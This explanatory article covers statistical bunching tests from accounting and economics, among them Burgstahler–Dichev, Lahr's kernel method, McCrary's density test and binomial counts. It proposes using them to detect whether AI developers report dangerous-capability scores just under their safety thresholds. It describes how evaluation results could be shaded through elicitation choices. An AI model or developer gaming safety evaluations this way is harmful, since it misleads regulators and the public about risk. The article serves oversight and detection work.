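# Bunching tests for AI risk scores: can a method that detects earnings management show whether developers report results just under their safety thresholds?

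## What is a bunching test, and why run one on AI risk scores?

A bunching test is a statistical check on whether people or firms have steered a number to the favourable side of a threshold. An analyst counts the observations close to the threshold and checks whether too many fall on the favourable side and too few on the other. Accounting researchers have used these tests on company profits since the 1990s. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time, now publish scores that bear on how dangerous their models are, and some of those scores also come with a threshold.

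Earnings management means making accounting or operating choices to move reported profit to a desired figure. Suppose that in mid-December, a firm with $100 million of assets is heading for a loss of $200,000 for the year. The loss is small for a firm of that size, and the managers can eliminate it. They can lower their estimate of how many customers will never pay their bills, which raises this year's profit without bringing in any cash. They can also ship January's orders in December or put off a repair. Together, these choices might turn the loss into a profit of $50,000.

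The term "earnings management" covers many legal practices. Healy and Wahlen's 1999 definition, which Needles, Powers and Senyigit discuss, centers on managers' use of judgment in financial reporting and in structuring transactions. Earnings management can also involve changes to a firm's operations. In *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, Roychowdhury found abnormal business operations among firms with small annual profits, and judged that loss avoidance explained them better than ordinary responses to economic circumstances did.

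The figure that a firm wants to reach is its benchmark. In the December case the benchmark is zero. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, discuss two others, last year's profit and the analysts' forecast. ("Benchmark" has another meaning in AI, where it denotes a standard set of test questions. To keep the two apart, AI test sets go by the name of evaluations from here on.)

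An outsider who sees one firm report a profit of $50,000 can conclude nothing, because some firms really do earn $50,000. A histogram of profits at thousands of firms is more informative. Its height, once smoothed, shows the density, which is how thickly the observations lie around a given value. There is no obvious business reason for the density to jump at exactly zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 firms were heading for a tiny loss and 100 for a tiny profit, and that 30 of the first group did what the December firm did. The histogram would show 70 tiny losses and 130 tiny profits, with the same 30 firms causing both the shortfall below zero and the surplus above it.

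Bunching is an excess of observations just on the favourable side of a threshold, compared with a smooth distribution. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) reported this pattern in company profits in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*. The distortion should occur only where profits are close to zero because, as Dechow and colleagues explain, if firms only want to avoid reporting a loss, a firm with a large loss gains nothing by reporting a slightly smaller one.

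### The scores that AI developers publish

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm, so an impressive skill does not qualify by itself. The tests vary widely in cost and in what they can prove. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, places automated question sets on scientific knowledge at the cheap end. The expensive end includes trials in which novices work through a simulated part of a weapons project, some with the model and some without it.

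A model's score depends partly on how hard the tester tries to draw out its best performance. This effort is called elicitation, and it includes the prompting, tools, training and number of attempts the tester uses. CSIS warns that performance varies substantially with these choices, so a tester can honestly report different scores for the same model on the same evaluation.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and how it will respond when a model reaches a threshold. Twelve companies had such a policy in December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers their thresholds.

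A safety threshold is the level of a capability or behaviour at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or bars release. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as METR quotes it, is a model's ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A test score can't show directly whether a model has reached that level. An evaluation threshold is a number set for one evaluation, which the developer treats as evidence on whether the model has reached the safety threshold. A bunching test needs this number because it uses the distance between each result and the threshold.

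Developers often report scores without stating a threshold. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examined OpenAI's biology results for its model o3. OpenAI reported four evaluations, and on three of them the model matched or substantially beat the human expert baseline. OpenAI did not say what result would have changed its mind about the risk. Scores like these are public and bear directly on danger, but a bunching test can't use them because there is no threshold to measure their distance from.

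Where evaluation thresholds do exist, developers publish a model's safety test results in its system card, a report released with the model. Some developers call it a model card.

### The developer's incentive

The developer often chooses the test, runs it, sets the threshold and faces the consequences if the model crosses it. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as normal practice for developers to specify the capabilities of concern and choose how to assess each model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, objects in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the companies also write the standards they grade themselves against. A firm that wants to avoid reporting a loss has less freedom than an AI developer, because it can adjust its reported profit but can't change the threshold, which is zero.

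METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment. A model that reaches a safety threshold may need new security measures and restrictions on its use before anyone can buy it, while a model that stops just short may go on sale as planned. The consequences for the developer therefore change sharply at the threshold, even though two models a single percentage point apart on a biology test are about equally dangerous.

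Developers also have some room to influence their scores. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer's limit on an evaluation is 50% and its best efforts at elicitation give 52%. Fewer attempts per question, a plainer prompt or a slightly earlier version of the model might give 49%. Each choice has some innocent justification, and none requires anyone to write down a false number. The December firm had similar room when it estimated its unpaid bills.

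Some critics of the AI industry also make the comparison with accounting. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that an AI company's verdict on its own models lacks credibility, just as a firm's audit of its own accounts would. If anything, the comparison understates the problem in AI. Listed companies have outside auditors, and the pattern at zero profit still appeared in their accounts. AI developers increasingly use outside testers, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these testers often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. One person quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described testers as having to "stay on their good side", meaning the developers'.

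In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for rigorous third-party assessment of the leading AI companies. Until such assessment exists, the public mostly learns what developers choose to publish. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) make that complaint in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* about the hacking incidents of July 2026, which became public only because the companies involved disclosed them. A bunching test is appealing in this situation because it uses only published scores and thresholds, so it requires neither access to the model nor the developer's cooperation.

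The incentive to report a score below the threshold is a reason to check for manipulation, but none of this is evidence that any developer has done it. Developers also have an incentive to report accurately, because it would be embarrassing if outside testers later contradicted a reassuring score. The Midas Project claims that developers seem to break safety commitments when those commitments conflict with releasing a model. Even if that is right, openly breaking a commitment is different from manipulating a test result.

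### Which side the excess lies on

Firms want to report earnings just above zero, so in accounting the excess lies just above the benchmark and the gap just below it. The pattern reverses for an AI risk score where low means safe. The developer with the 50% limit wants to score below it. Shading a 52% result to 49% moves a score from just above the limit to just below it, so the excess lies just below the threshold and the gap just above. A pile of scores just above the limit would, if anything, be evidence against shading, because those are the results a developer would want to shade.

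The side of the cutoff where results bunch depends on what the person who controls them wants. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) illustrates this with teachers who can alter their students' marks. Marks bunch just above the cutoff if the teacher gains from lifting students over it, and just below if she gains from moving them below it.

Air pollution reports from Chinese cities are a closer model for AI risk scores than company profits are, because the cities measured their own performance and wanted a low number. Each city reported a daily air pollution index, and a day at or below 100 counted as a "blue sky day". From 2003, a city needed at least 80% blue sky days in a year, among other criteria, to qualify for a national environmental award. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* found a significant discontinuity at 100 in the official reports of 37 large cities from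 2000 to 2009, and it was larger after 2003. Cities that won the award were less likely to report a figure right above 100 when they were close to the annual target. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) ran a discontinuity test on reported concentrations of PM10, a class of fine airborne particles, and judged that about half of the cities had reported dubious figures at the blue-sky cutoff.

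| Reported number | What the reporter wants | Where the excess would lie | Where the gap would lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's annual profit | To be above zero | Just above zero | Just below zero |
| A city's air pollution index | To be at or below 100 | At 100 or just below | Just above 100 |
| An AI risk score where low means safe | To be below the limit | Just below the limit | Just above the limit |
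| An AI safety score where high means safe | To be above the minimum | Just above the minimum | Just below the minimum |

The last row is included because higher is safer for some scores, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. To pool both kinds of score, we can convert each one into a score margin, which is the distance between the reported score and its threshold, with negative values on the safe side. A risk score of 49% against a limit of 50% and a refusal rate of 96% against a required minimum of 95% both have a margin of minus one point. On this scale, the suspicious excess always lies just below zero, whereas in earnings data it lies just above zero.

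### Earlier work, and three questions to keep apart

Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, traces one family of bunching methods to research on taxation and notes that it has spread to many other fields. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets*, applied the version used in accounting to Chinese regional growth figures. They found that prefectures just met or beat their growth targets about five times as often as they just missed them.

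Bunching tests do not seem to have been applied to AI risk scores. Searches in October 2026, including of arXiv, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, found no published examples, though a study may exist under another name. Most of the results were about methods, such as *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026), which covers scores that take only separate values and is not about AI safety. The closest AI source was *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from the AI developer Cohere. It argues that rules based on the amount of computing used in training could tempt developers to game the limit, but it tests no data. For now, any bunching calculation on AI scores is an illustration from published numbers, with no earlier result to check it against.

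Such a calculation raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the scores cluster on the safe side of their thresholds. We can answer it by counting, once someone has decided which scores to include and how near a threshold a score must be to count as close.

A cluster of results just under a threshold would not necessarily mean misreporting. In accounting, LSE Business Review's *Evidence suggests that firms set targets to avoid small losses* (2016) gives target-setting as another possible explanation for the gap at zero, since a firm that plans for a small profit and works towards it may earn one. A developer could likewise keep training a model until its rate of bad behaviour fell below the limit, and then report the rate truthfully.

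Whether the available data could show a cluster, or rule one out, depends partly on the test's power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. Power depends on the number of observations, and scores from successive models of one developer are likely to resemble each other. Their effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information, may therefore be well below the number of scores. Even with many models, a bunching test could miss shading that lowers a developer's scores without leaving a jump at the threshold. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) studies a related problem, in which researchers publish only their more striking statistical results, and proves that simple forms of this selection produce the same distribution as honest reporting of larger effects.

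## How does the Burgstahler–Dichev histogram test work?

The test compares the number of firms in a narrow histogram bin beside zero with the average number in the two adjacent bins. If the histogram is smooth, the two numbers should be close. Burgstahler and Dichev used the test in 1997 to measure the shortage of firms just below zero and the surplus just above.

Hayn had noticed the gap two years earlier, in 1995. According to *Earnings Management in the Aftermath of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity Disappearance*, she assumed that earnings would follow a normal distribution without manipulation, and used a binomial test to find where the actual counts departed from it. But earnings aren't normally distributed. *An improved test for earnings management using kernel density estimation* (Lahr, 2014) found heavy tails and a skew towards losses in American data, so some departures from a normal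 curve would appear even if no firm had managed its earnings. Burgstahler and Dichev made the weaker assumption that the distribution is fairly smooth. In 1999, Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser used a similar statistic and added analysts' forecasts to the benchmarks.

### Which profits went into the histogram

Burgstahler and Dichev studied US firms from 1976 to 1994, according to Degiannakis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) in *An Alternative Approach to Detect Earnings Management to Meet or Beat Benchmarks*. Burgstahler and Dichev left out banks, other financial institutions and firms in regulated industries. They divided each firm's net income by its market value at the start of the year, so a firm worth $100 million that earned $250,000 enters the histogram at 0.0025.

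Burgstahler and Dichev also made a histogram of changes in profit, because a comfortably profitable firm may still want to avoid reporting less profit than the year before. Lahr, who made his data comparable with theirs, divided each change by the firm's market value at the start of the earlier year.

The test divides earnings by market value because, as Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) explain in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, large firms' earnings are higher on average and vary far more in dollars. Large firms can also manage their earnings by more dollars, because they have more operating and investment decisions to adjust and because the amount that auditors treat as too small to matter generally rises with firm size.

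Burgstahler and Chuk argue that the benefit of reporting a profit instead of a loss is roughly fixed, while the cost of managing earnings rises with the size of the adjustment. Beyond some distance below zero, the cost exceeds the benefit. This distance determines how wide the gap in the histogram should be, and it varies with firm size.

### The statistic, step by step

Let N be the total number of firms, n(i) the number in bin i, and p(i) the share of all firms in that bin, n(i)/N. The expected count is the average of the two neighbouring bins:

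expected n(i) = ½ · [n(i−1) + n(i+1)]

The actual count will rarely equal this average, even without manipulation, because counts fluctuate by chance. To judge whether a difference is large, we need to know how much it would typically vary by chance alone.

Suppose that each firm falls into bin i with probability p(i), independently of the other firms. The count in the bin then has the variance of a binomial variable, N·p(i)·(1−p(i)). The two neighbours together have a share of p(i−1)+p(i+1), so their combined count has a variance of N·(p(i−1)+p(i+1))·(1−p(i−1)−p(i+1)). The expected count is half of that combined count, and halving a quantity divides its variance by four. Burgstahler and Dichev add the two parts:

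variance = N·p(i)·(1−p(i)) + ¼·N·(p(i−1)+p(i+1))·(1−p(i−1)−p(i+1))

The standardized difference is the actual count minus the expected count, divided by the square root of this variance. If the histogram is smooth and N is large, the standardized difference roughly follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so it should fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about one time in twenty.

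Here is an example with invented numbers, first for 1,000 firms and then for 50 firms in the same proportions.

| Step | 1,000 firms | 50 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Counts in three adjacent bins | 40, 20, 80 | 2, 1, 4 |
| Expected count in the middle bin | 60 | 3 |
| Actual minus expected | −40 | −2 |
| Variance | 19.6 + 26.4 = 46.0 | 0.98 + 1.32 = 2.30 |
| Square root of the variance | 6.78 | 1.52 |
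| Standardized difference | −5.9 | −1.3 |

In both samples the middle bin has a third of the expected number of firms. Chance is not a credible explanation with 1,000 firms, but with 50, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The statistic grows with the square root of the sample size, so twenty times as many firms make it about four and a half times as large. The normal approximation is also poor when a bin contains a single firm, and Lahr advises using the binomial distribution for small counts in his own version of the test. Any collection of AI risk scores is likely to be much closer in size to the sample of 50 than to the thousands of firms in the accounting studies.

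The variance formula contains a small error. It adds the two parts as if the counts were independent, but they aren't quite, because a firm in the middle bin can't also be in a neighbouring one. Lahr points out that the full variance has another term, N·p(i)·(p(i−1)+p(i+1)). In the example with 1,000 firms, this adds 2.4 to the variance and moves the statistic from −5.9 to about −5.7. Omitting the term makes results look slightly stronger than they are, but is very unlikely to produce a finding by itself.

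### What Burgstahler and Dichev found

For the level of profit, the standardized difference was −8.00 in the bin just below zero and 5.88 in the bin just above. Lahr quotes both figures and gives the bin width as 0.0025. In a smooth distribution, values this large would almost never occur by chance. Changes in profit showed the same pattern, with too few small decreases and too many small increases. In Lahr's data for 1977 to 1994, the statistic for changes is −8.4 just below zero and 5.9 just above, with bins about 0.0021 wide.

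Burgstahler and Dichev also found evidence that firms used both cash flow from operations and changes in working capital to increase earnings. They offered two theories about the motive. One is that suppliers, lenders and employees rely on rough rules when they deal with a firm, so a firm that has made any profit gets better terms. The other draws on prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as zero.

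For AI score margins, shading would reverse the signs, with a positive statistic just below zero and a negative one just above.

The two statistics partly depend on each other, because each distorted bin helps to set the expected count for the other. In the introduction's invented example, 30 firms crossed zero, leaving 70 tiny losses and 130 tiny profits. If the next bin on each side has 100 firms, the bin below zero has neighbours of 100 and 130, so its expected count is 115 and its shortfall is 45. The bin above zero has neighbours of 70 and 100, so its expected count is 85 and its surplus is also 45. Both figures exaggerate the number of firms that moved by half.

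The standardized differences in this example are −4.0 and 3.5. Their sizes differ, although both gaps are 45, because a fuller bin has a larger variance. This may partly explain why Burgstahler and Dichev's statistic was larger below zero than above it.

So the shortfall in a bin is not a count of the firms that managed their earnings. Lahr objects more generally that all such counts, including Burgstahler and Dichev's, can rise or fall depending on the assumed shape of the distribution and the bin width.

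The test assumes that the counts in the three bins would lie on a straight line without manipulation, so a smooth but curved distribution can produce a false positive. Suppose that 1,000 firms form a smooth hill, and that the three bins at its top contain 60, 100 and 60. The formula gives an expected count of 60 for the middle bin, so the standardized difference is 3.7, although no firm has managed its earnings. Lahr cites a warning by Holland that the test is unreliable when the peak of the distribution is next to the threshold. This is probably a minor worry for company profits, since the median profit in Lahr's sample was about 4% of market value, well above zero. AI scores would lack this distance from the threshold if developers set their limits close to where their models usually score.

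### How much depends on the bin width

The analyst has to choose how wide to make the bins, and Burgstahler and Chuk explain why bins that are too wide or too narrow make the gap below zero harder to see. Suppose firms can raise their reported profit by at most 0.005 of market value. If the bins are 0.05 wide, most firms in the first loss bin are too far from zero to reach it, so the few that cross over barely reduce the bin's count. If the bins are 0.0005 wide, firms cross over from as many as ten bins away. The bin just below zero then loses firms, but so does its neighbour on the left, which lowers the expected count and hides part of the gap. The best width is close to the amount by which a typical firm can manage its earnings.

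This is also why a fixed width in dollars works badly. Durtschi and Easton, who attribute the gap to scaling and sample selection, found no discontinuity in unscaled profits with bins $100,000 wide. In Burgstahler and Chuk's data, the median market value was $7.5 million in the smallest quarter of firms and about $2 billion in the largest, so a $100,000 bin is 1.3% of the first value and 0.005% of the second. When Burgstahler and Chuk adjusted the width to firm size, they found significant gaps in the three groups of larger firms and inconclusive evidence in the smallest.

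Degiannakis and colleagues report that published bin widths for scaled profits range from 0.0025 to 0.01, and the choice affects the test statistic. Lahr applied the Burgstahler–Dichev formula to the same 78,923 observations from 1976 to 1994 at three widths. The statistic just below zero was −10.2 with bins 0.0027 wide and −14.3 with bins 0.0057 wide. Wider bins contain more firms, which increases the statistic's magnitude as long as the bins don't extend far beyond the gap. In his data for 1995 to 2010, the statistic for the surplus just above zero fell from 4.0 at a width of 0.0092 to 3.1 at 0.0115.

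The choice of bin width doesn't put the gap at zero in doubt for 1976 to 1994, since the statistic is very large at every width Lahr tried. The choice matters more with weaker data, where one reasonable width might give a statistic of 1.5 and another 2.5, and a researcher could report whichever suited their argument. The researcher can also shift all the bins to the left or right, but a declared threshold removes most of that freedom because one bin edge has to lie exactly on it.

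### Lahr's attempt to take the choice away

Lahr replaces the histogram with a kernel density estimate, which puts a small hump over each observation and adds the humps together to form a smooth curve. The width of the humps, called the bandwidth, has much the same effect as the bin width. A bandwidth that is too small makes the curve follow random variation in the data, and one that is too large smooths over a real jump, leaving the data on both sides far from the curve.

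Earlier researchers usually took the bandwidth from a formula known as Silverman's rule of thumb, which suits data that follow a normal distribution. Lahr lets the data reject a bandwidth that is too large. His procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with the bandwidth from the rule of thumb and draw the curve.
2. Add up the area under the curve from left to right. This gives the share of firms that should lie below each level of profit. Find the point where this share differs most from the actual share.
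3. Draw many new samples from the data, with replacement, each as large as the original. (Lahr drew 2,000.) This is the bootstrap, and the spread across the samples indicates how far the actual share at that point could vary by chance.
4. If the curve lies outside that range, reduce the bandwidth. If it lies inside, increase it. Stop when the curve just touches the edge of the range.
5. Take an interval one bandwidth wide on each side of the point, and compare the actual number of firms in each interval with the number under the curve.

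The last step compares p, the actual share of firms in an interval, with q, the share under the curve. The statistic is √N·(p−q)/√(q·(1−q)), and the analyst interprets it the same way as the standardized difference.

The analyst does not have to specify where the jump is. In Lahr's full sample of 175,349 observations, the largest difference between the curve and the data occurred only 16 observations to the right of zero. A location so close to the line between profit and loss would be hard to explain by sampling chance.

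The statistics are smaller than those from Burgstahler and Dichev's formula, but still very large. The table shows the results of both tests on Lahr's data for 1976 to 1994. Each row uses a different shape of hump, for which the bootstrap gives a different bandwidth. Lahr used that bandwidth as the bin width for the older test.

| Shape of hump | Width | Burgstahler–Dichev, below and above zero | Lahr, below and above zero |
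|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve (Gaussian) | 0.0027 | −10.2 and 7.6 | −7.1 and 6.3 |
| Flat block (uniform) | 0.0043 | −12.9 and 9.0 | −7.4 and 6.1 |
| Arch (Epanechnikov) | 0.0057 | −14.3 and 10.0 | −6.5 and 4.6 |

The difference matters more in single years, when the sample shrinks to between about 3,000 and 7,000 firms. For the level of profit, the Burgstahler–Dichev test gives a significant result at the 10% level in 31 of the 35 years from 1976 to 2010. Lahr's test, with arch-shaped humps, does so in 18 years, none of them after 2003. He concludes that the older test rejects smoothness far too often. He may be right, but he bases this on inspecting the graphs for each year. Nobody knows in which years firms really did manage their earnings, so finding fewer significant results doesn't by itself show that his test is more accurate.

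The analyst still has to choose the shape of the hump and the confidence level for the bootstrap. Degiannakis and colleagues object that the starting bandwidth is also arbitrary, though it should matter little if step 4 gives the same result from different starting bandwidths. The curve comes from reported profits, including any that firms have managed, and Lahr accepts that the distribution of unmanaged profits cannot be known from such data.

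### Rounding can imitate a gap

Lahr's study of analysts' forecasts shows how rounding can distort a histogram, which is also a risk with test scores. Data providers usually record profit per share to the nearest cent. If a firm with a million shares earns $90,000 against a forecast of $91,000, it misses by a tenth of a cent per share, which rounds to zero. Many small misses and small successes therefore pile up at exactly zero, leaving a thin empty strip on each side.

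When Lahr left out forecast errors of exactly zero, the Burgstahler–Dichev statistic for forecasts made a month before the announcement was −14.1 just below zero and −13.8 just above, meaning that fewer firms than expected had narrowly missed or narrowly beaten the forecast. He then put the zeros back and added a random amount of up to half a cent, in either direction, to every forecast error. This undid the rounding without changing any figure by more than its existing rounding error. His own test then gave 1.0 and 1.6, neither significant, while the Burgstahler–Dichev test still gave 3.0 and 4.5. Lahr concedes that some firms may be managing their profits to within half a cent of the forecast, but rounding alone is enough to produce the pattern.

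Scores on AI evaluations come in steps as well. On an evaluation with 50 questions, a model that answers each question once can score 48% or 50% but not 49%. A histogram with bins one percentage point wide would alternate between filled and empty bins, even if the developer reported every result honestly.

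## How do McCrary's test and its successors work?

McCrary's test estimates the height of a distribution at a threshold twice, once from the observations below it and once from those above, and checks whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. Keeping the two sides separate avoids a problem with the Burgstahler–Dichev statistic, which compares a bin with neighbours on both sides of it, so a distortion on one side of the threshold affects the figure for the other.

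### Why economists needed the test

Economists use the test to check studies that rely on regression discontinuity, a method that compares people or places just either side of a cutoff. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2022), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, give the example of Head Start, a social services programme. In 1965 the US government offered counties with poverty rates above about 59.2% help in applying for Head Start money. Counties at 59% and 60% should be much alike in other respects, so if fewer children later died in the counties at 60%, the extra help is a good candidate for the cause.

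The comparison fails if the counties can choose their side of the cutoff. These counties could not, because the government used poverty rates from 1960, before the programme existed. Students and teachers, however, can often influence which side a score falls on. Sales and Hansen (2019), in *Limitless Regression Discontinuity*, reanalysed data from a Canadian university that put students on probation if their first-year grades fell below a cutoff. Some students appear to have adjusted their averages precisely enough to avoid probation. Rosenman and Rajkumar (2019), in *Optimized Partial Identification Bounds for Regression Discontinuity Designs with Manipulation*, cite teachers in New York who altered test scores to meet performance standards. A student who manages to stay above the cutoff is probably more determined than one who falls short, so a later difference between them may have nothing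 to do with probation.

McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, explains the idea behind his test with two waiting rooms. (Later authors usually cite the journal version, McCrary (2008).) A doctor randomly sends heart patients to room A or room B, planning to give everyone in A a drug and everyone in B a placebo. If some patients find out and move to A, the experiment is ruined, but room A will be crowded, which is visible even to someone who knows nothing else about the patients.

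McCrary also simulated a case in which people want a low number, as an AI developer does with a risk score. In the simulation, 50,000 workers could get free job training if their income was below a limit. Some of those who would gain most from the training cut their hours to qualify. The density of incomes was smooth at the limit without the programme, but with it there were too many workers just below the limit and too few just above.

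Manipulation produces this kind of jump only when people can control their scores precisely. A student who studies harder raises her expected mark, but whether she finishes one point above or below the cutoff still depends on luck. McCrary calls this partial manipulation, and it usually does no harm to a regression discontinuity study.

The test became a routine check. Bugni and Canay (2020), in *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics in the Regression Discontinuity*, surveyed 62 regression discontinuity papers published in leading economics journals from 2011 to 2015 and found that 43 included a check for manipulation or something similar. According to *Score manipulation, density continuity and intent‐to‐treat effect for regression discontinuity*, studies in which McCrary's test rejects a smooth density are extremely rare, perhaps partly because they are hard to publish.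 Researchers who run the test on their own design hope to find no manipulation, whereas for company profits or AI risk scores, manipulation is the subject of study. McCrary also had this use in mind when he mentioned tax avoidance.

### McCrary's test, step by step

1. Draw a very fine histogram with one bin edge exactly on the threshold, so that no bin mixes the two sides. McCrary suggests a bin width of twice the standard deviation of the data divided by √n, where n is the number of observations. Divide each bin's count by n times the bin width, which turns its height into a density.
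2. Take the bins above the threshold and fit a straight line through their heights. Bins next to the threshold get the most weight, and the weight falls steadily to zero at a distance h, the bandwidth.
3. Read off the height at which the line meets the threshold. This is f₊, the estimated density just above. Do the same with the bins below the threshold to get f₋.
4. Subtract the logarithms: θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋.

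A θ of zero means the two heights are equal. A positive θ means the density is higher just above the threshold, as in earnings data. If developers shaded AI score margins, θ would be negative. Because θ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the upper height to the lower, a θ of 0.5 means the upper side is about 1.65 times as high as the lower.

The straight lines account for the slope of the density near the threshold. If the density rises towards the threshold, the average height of the nearest bins underestimates the density at the threshold, whereas a line extends the trend to that point. Ordinary kernel curves, which Lahr used for profits, are too low at the threshold when an analyst fits them to one side only, because there are no observations beyond it to contribute to the estimate.

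To judge whether θ is large, we divide it by its standard error:

standard error of θ = √[ (1/(n·h)) · (24/5) · (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) ]

Here n is the total number of observations, h is the bandwidth, and f₊ and f₋ are the two estimated densities. The constant 24/5 is specific to the triangular weights in step 2. If the true density is smooth, θ divided by its standard error roughly follows a standard normal distribution, as the standardized difference does.

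Suppose we have 1,000 AI score margins, a bandwidth of five percentage points, and fitted lines that meet the threshold at densities of 0.05 per point on the safe side (below zero) and 0.03 on the unsafe side. Then θ is ln(0.03/0.05), or −0.51. Its standard error is √[(1/5,000) · 4.8 · (33.3 + 20)], or 0.23. Dividing θ by its standard error gives −2.3, which is significant at the 5% level. With 50 margins and the same densities, the standard error is 1.01 and the ratio is −0.5, which is not significant.

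In the formula, n·h·f is roughly the number of observations within one bandwidth of the threshold. In the larger example, this gives 250 margins on the safe side and 150 on the unsafe side. If we compared only those two counts, the standard error of the log ratio would be about √(1/250 + 1/150), or 0.10. McCrary's standard error is √4.8, or about 2.2, times as large. It is larger because the test estimates the height at the threshold itself, since part of the difference between 250 and 150 might come from an ordinary slope.

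### How well it works, and what the analyst still chooses

McCrary checked the formula on simulated data with no jump. With 1,000 observations, a test at the 5% level falsely detected a jump between 4% and 7% of the time, which is close to the intended rate. The typical standard error in that simulation was 0.18, so a jump had to be about 40% to reach significance.

The bin width hardly matters as long as the bandwidth covers more than about ten bins, because the straight line averages over them. The bandwidth matters a great deal, because a wide one fits a straight line to what may be a curve, while a narrow one leaves few observations. In the simulation with 1,000 observations, halving the bandwidth reduced the average error in the estimate of θ from −0.042 to −0.006 but increased the estimate's random variation from 0.18 to 0.26.

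McCrary gives a formula for the bandwidth but recommends treating it as a guide. He thinks the best method is to look at the histogram and the fitted curve together, choose the bandwidth by eye, and report how far it is from the formula's value. He did this for two kinds of vote in the US House of Representatives.

McCrary's first example was popular elections to the House, where nobody can steer thousands of secret ballots to a narrow win. Among 16,917 contested elections from 1900 to 1990, θ was −0.060 with a standard error of 0.108, so there was no sign of a jump in density at the point where the Democratic candidate wins. The second example was 35,052 votes by House members, who vote in public and can trade favours. The bills most likely to reach the floor may also be those expected to pass narrowly. For these votes, θ was 0.521 with a standard error of 0.079, so the density just above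 50% was about 1.7 times the density just below. In the raw histogram, bills passed by one or two votes 2.6 times as often as they failed by one or two.

McCrary used a bandwidth of 3 percentage points for the members' votes, where the formula gave 11.4, and 2 points for the popular elections, where it gave 13. His choices were sensible because the formula's bandwidths smoothed over detail that was clear in the histogram. The jump in the members' votes is also too large to result from the choice of bandwidth. With weaker data, though, an analyst who can cut the bandwidth by three quarters has about as much freedom as one who chooses the bin width in an earnings study.

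### Estimating the density without bins

Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2019), in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*, estimate the density without a histogram. They start with the share of observations at or below each value. As the value increases, this share rises in steps from zero to one. It rises fastest where the observations are most concentrated, so its slope estimates the density.

Cattaneo and colleagues fit a smooth curve, normally a quadratic, to the part of the staircase near the threshold, separately on each side. The slope of each curve at the threshold, adjusted for the share of observations on that side, gives the density there. Their statistic is the difference between the two densities, rather than between their logarithms, divided by its standard error. The staircase needs no bins, so only the bandwidth has to be chosen, and they provide a rule for calculating it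 from the data. The bandwidth can differ between the two sides.

This change mainly adds convenience, since McCrary's results barely depended on the bins. The test still relies on a normal approximation, which needs a fair number of observations near the threshold.

### Counting the scores on either side

In the binomial test, the analyst chooses a narrow window around the threshold and counts the observations on each side. If the window is so narrow that chance alone decides the side, each observation is like a fair coin toss, and the binomial distribution gives the exact probability of any split.

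Suppose k models score within two percentage points of a limit, all on the safe side. If each score independently had an even chance of falling on either side, the probability of this would be 1/2ᵏ. That is 1/16 (6.3%) for four scores and 1/32 (3.1%) for five, so at least five scores are needed to give a significant result at the 5% level. This probability is a one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided towards the safe side. A one-sided test suits AI scores because only an excess on the safe side would suggest shading.

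A few scores on the unsafe side raise the requirement quickly:

| Nearby scores on the unsafe side | Fewest nearby scores needed in total | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.033 |

The coin tosses must be independent, and five versions of one model may amount to only one or two.

The analyst also has to choose the window. Software by Cattaneo and colleagues runs the binomial test in ten windows of increasing width. *Specification Checks*, a section of an online statistics guide, reproduces an example of its output. The narrowest window has 28 observations below the cutoff and 20 above, with a two-sided p-value of 0.31, and the widest has 249 and 218, with a p-value of 0.17. None of the ten results is significant. But an analyst who tries ten windows and reports only the one with the lowest p-value will raise a false alarm more than 5% of the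 time.

Bugni and Canay fix the number of observations instead of the width. Their test takes the q observations nearest to the threshold, regardless of side, and counts how many lie above it. If the density is continuous at the threshold and the q observations are close enough to it, each is about equally likely to fall on either side. The test is two-sided, which doubles the p-value, so rejecting continuity requires at least six observations at the 5% level and eight at the 1% level.

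They choose q with a formula that gives a smaller number where the density is steep or low at the threshold. In data on 6,559 House elections, the formula gave a q of 138, and the Democrat had won 73 of those 138 elections. The p-value was 0.55, which agrees with McCrary's finding for popular elections. Their test also makes weaker assumptions about the shape of the distribution, because it allows kinks in the density, while McCrary's requires the density to have three derivatives everywhere except at the threshold.

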